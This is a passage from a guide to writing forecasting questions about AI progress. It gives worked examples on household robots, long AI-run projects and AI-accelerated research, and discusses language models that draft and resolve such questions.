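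A later Manifold market, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, has a more flexible fallback. If no result settled the question, its creator, who promised not to trade, would resolve it to their own probability that an existing AI could out-forecast the community with four months of one engineer's time. Resolving to a percentage avoids turning an 80% judgment into a "no". For traders who trust the creator's judgment, the best guess at the final percentage is also their probability that AI could do it, but other traders have to forecast the creator's opinion. By contrast, Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which asked when AI would make better forecasts than people, was annulled after 185 people had taken part.

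### Step 6: test the draft on odd futures

Tetlock's clairvoyance test catches ambiguity: a question passes if someone who could see the future could settle it. Treasurers Roundtable's *TR 2021 Strategic Foresight* (2021) contrasts "Will I fall in love?", which fails the test, with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?", which passes. Similarly, FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which may come months apart.

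The marriage question also shows the test's limit. The clairvoyant can answer it perfectly and still not tell the person what they wanted to know, because love and marriage don't always go together.

A second test is to write half a dozen short descriptions of possible futures and resolve the question in each. They should include one where the development the question is meant to track occurs but the question doesn't resolve "yes", one where it resolves "yes" without that development, one where the main source used to resolve it shuts down, and one where a company has the ability but keeps it secret. Two people who didn't write the question should resolve each case separately. The wording is ambiguous if they disagree, and the question is misaligned if they agree on an answer that would lead the planner to the wrong decision.

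### Step 7: plan for revision

Forecasters need fixed rules, so the writer should plan to replace a question rather than edit it. The criteria can name a review date and events that would trigger an earlier review, such as the best model scoring above 90% on the benchmark or the publisher changing its tasks. If the question no longer serves its purpose, the writer can add a successor and keep both open for a few months. If the same forecasters put the old question at 60% and the new one at 35%, the difference is mainly due to the wording.

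### A question about robots

Suppose a labor ministry wants to know whether robots will soon replace people in varied physical work, and someone proposes this question:

> By the end of 2030, will a robot assemble a model car from written instructions without human help?

A fuller version would be:

Suppose a question writer wants to learn whether robots can do varied physical work without special preparation. The question could ask, "By the end of 2030, will a robot that is on sale do at least 90 of 100 household jobs in homes it has never entered?" A tester with no financial tie to the manufacturer chooses ten occupied homes. On the day of the test, the tester draws ten jobs for each home from a public list of 200, which includes making beds, cooking simple meals and assembling furniture. Nobody may control the robot remotely. A job counts if the robot finishes it to the resident's satisfaction,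 breaks nothing, takes at most twice as long as a paid worker and costs no more than that worker's wage. Only the first registered test of each robot model counts, and the tester publishes all 100 results. The site's administrators resolve the question from those results. If nobody has run the test, three roboticists, named before the question opens, estimate the chance that the best robot on sale would have passed, and the question resolves to their median estimate.

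This mainly fixes under-representation, because a single demonstration leaves out reliability, cost and unfamiliar surroundings. If the jobs are independent, a robot that succeeds at 95% of them has a 99% chance of passing, while one that succeeds at 85% has a 10% chance. Without the rule on attempts, the weaker robot could take the test seven times and have about an even chance of passing at least once. The fallback makes it less likely that the question wrongly resolves no just because nobody ran the test.

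The new test has considerable drawbacks. Anyone can check the old question by watching a video of a model car, but the new one needs ten households, a tester and several days of work. Residents may also have different standards, which brings back some ambiguity. A first success on the model car might give the ministry early warning, so it should keep the old question as part of a cluster. Neither question covers scale, since a robot could pass when only 500 exist. A third question could count robots doing paid work.

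### A question about long projects

An employer who wants to know when AI can take over a three-month project might start with this:

> By the end of 2028, will METR report an AI model with an 80% time horizon of at least 500 hours?

A version closer to the employer's purpose would be:

To learn whether an employer could give AI a long project and mostly leave it alone, a question could ask, "In a trial during 2028, will one AI system complete at least 8 of 10 real projects?" Under its criteria, a sponsor draws the ten projects by lot from work that organizations were about to give to contractors. Each project should take a person 400 to 600 hours. At least five must depend on suppliers, officials or members of the public, and at most three may be mainly software. The client answers questions as it would for a contractor, but reviews the work no more than once a month. A project counts as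 complete if a specialist who doesn't know whether a person or an AI did the work judges that it meets the original brief. The sponsor publishes the ten verdicts by 31 March 2029. If the sponsor hasn't committed the money by 1 January 2028, the site annuls the question.

This includes unclear goals and other people, which METR's self-contained tasks mostly leave out. It also no longer depends on which tasks METR is using in 2028 or whether they are long enough to measure such a horizon.

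The trial would be expensive. If contractors charge $100 an hour, the ten projects are worth about $500,000, and clients may have to pay again for any that the AI ruins. Ten projects is also a small sample. An AI that succeeds on 60% of such projects has a 17% chance of passing, and one that succeeds on 90% has a 7% chance of failing. METR can publish a new horizon whenever it tests a model, but this trial would give one result after most of a year, so the horizon is still useful for following the trend between trials.

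### A question about automated AI research

A government wants to know whether AI will shorten the time it has to react to each new generation of models. The obvious question is:

> Will AI double the speed of AI research by the end of 2028?

This could refer to uplift or to the pace of progress. A clearer version would be:

> In the second half of 2028, will AI assistance make any company's models improve at least three times as fast as they otherwise would? The intent is to learn how much AI is speeding up AI progress. The share of code that AI writes and the time it saves staff are not enough to show this. An outside assessor with access to the company's models and records measures how fast its best models, released or not, gain on an index of many benchmarks, and divides that by the pace the same staff and computing would have achieved without AI assistance. The assessor publishes a central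 estimate by 30 June 2029. If there are several estimates, the highest counts. If no company allows an assessment, five experts, named before the question opens, estimate the probability from public evidence, and the question resolves to their median.

This removes the ambiguity between uplift and pace. It also removes a source of irrelevant variance by excluding progress from extra computing or from training methods that people developed without AI. The threshold of three is a starting point. A threshold of two might be too easy to be informative, because the AI Futures Project already estimated a factor of 1.7 in November 2026.

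The answer to a question about how much AI speeds up a company's progress depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Companies also control access to the evidence, and if several assessors make random errors, using the highest estimate makes a "yes" more likely. A government that needs time to react may care about the total pace of progress, whatever its cause, so it should also ask how fast a public index is rising, which outsiders can check. Asking about the speed-up from AI in two successive half-years would also give some evidence of whether it is reinforcing itself.

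### Letting language models do the work

Language models can already write and resolve simpler questions cheaply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes AI agents that drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles. Other agents checked the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve them. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499.

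An expert forecaster resolved 100 of these by hand and annulled three. The researchers used this to estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, though their 95% interval ran from 1.1% to 8.4%. Their questions also had to resolve within about three months, which leaves little time for sources to change. Experts who rated 149 of the questions accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as flawed.

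The AI resolvers were wrong on about 5% of questions. They had particular trouble confirming that something had not happened when no news outlet would have reported it either way. This matters for AI questions because an agent may organize a birthday party without leaving a public record. The main topics included regulation, markets and wars, and the researchers left focusing on AI development to future work.

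The study also gives some support to breaking questions into parts. On 500 questions, an AI's average Brier score, the squared error of its probabilities, improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it first forecast three to five related subquestions. Subquestions may therefore help to predict an answer someone can look up, but the result is weaker evidence that a cluster of questions can stand in for an answer nobody can look up.

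For now, a planner could use language models to draft questions and suggest unusual scenarios, then personally choose what to measure and check that the questions match that intent. Faster resolution would also make larger clusters of questions more practical, since careful resolution by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance.

### What the writer has to trade

**Making a question less ambiguous can make it leave out part of what it was meant to measure.** For a study of AI risk, FRI wanted a definition of "existential catastrophe" close to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia. After interviewing experts, the researchers couldn't find satisfactory criteria for dystopia, so they asked only about extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A critic wanted the question to cover AI takeover too, and suggested asking whether the AIs in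 control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. That would be closer to the concern behind the question, but a resolver would have to judge what the AIs could do as well as what they had done.

**A larger cluster of questions spreads forecasters' attention.** In CSET's study of the Defense Department, nearly 400 people made just over 2,700 forecasts, or about seven each. Having fewer people per question may not matter much, since Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on questions with 25 to 100 forecasters. Effort may matter more. Despite prize money, the AI tournament's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for comparable questions across Metaculus. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder or the forecasters less careful. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers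 even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. A writer with few forecasters should probably choose four or five proxies with different weaknesses over twenty similar ones.

**A question that stays closer to its purpose usually takes more research to resolve.** An administrator can look up a benchmark score in minutes, but the household test takes days and the project trial takes months. Writing good questions also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their method, and suggest shorter interviews that lead to only one or two questions each. The extra work is easiest to justify when many decisions depend on the answer.

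### Designs that still need testing

In a later class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said there was "some evidence" that clustering would work. Most results since then have been about how well forecasters predict individual questions. The conditional-trees study compared the questions themselves, but it measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds. The first chance to check whether they do will come when questions resolve in 2030.

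Researchers could test some designs sooner by using past developments whose outcome people now agree on, such as whether a technology spread quickly. For each development, they could write a single question and a cluster of questions using only what people knew beforehand. AI models whose training data ends before the outcome could forecast both, and the researchers could then check which design more often gave the right impression of what happened. This test would leave out the disputed constructs that are hardest to write questions about.
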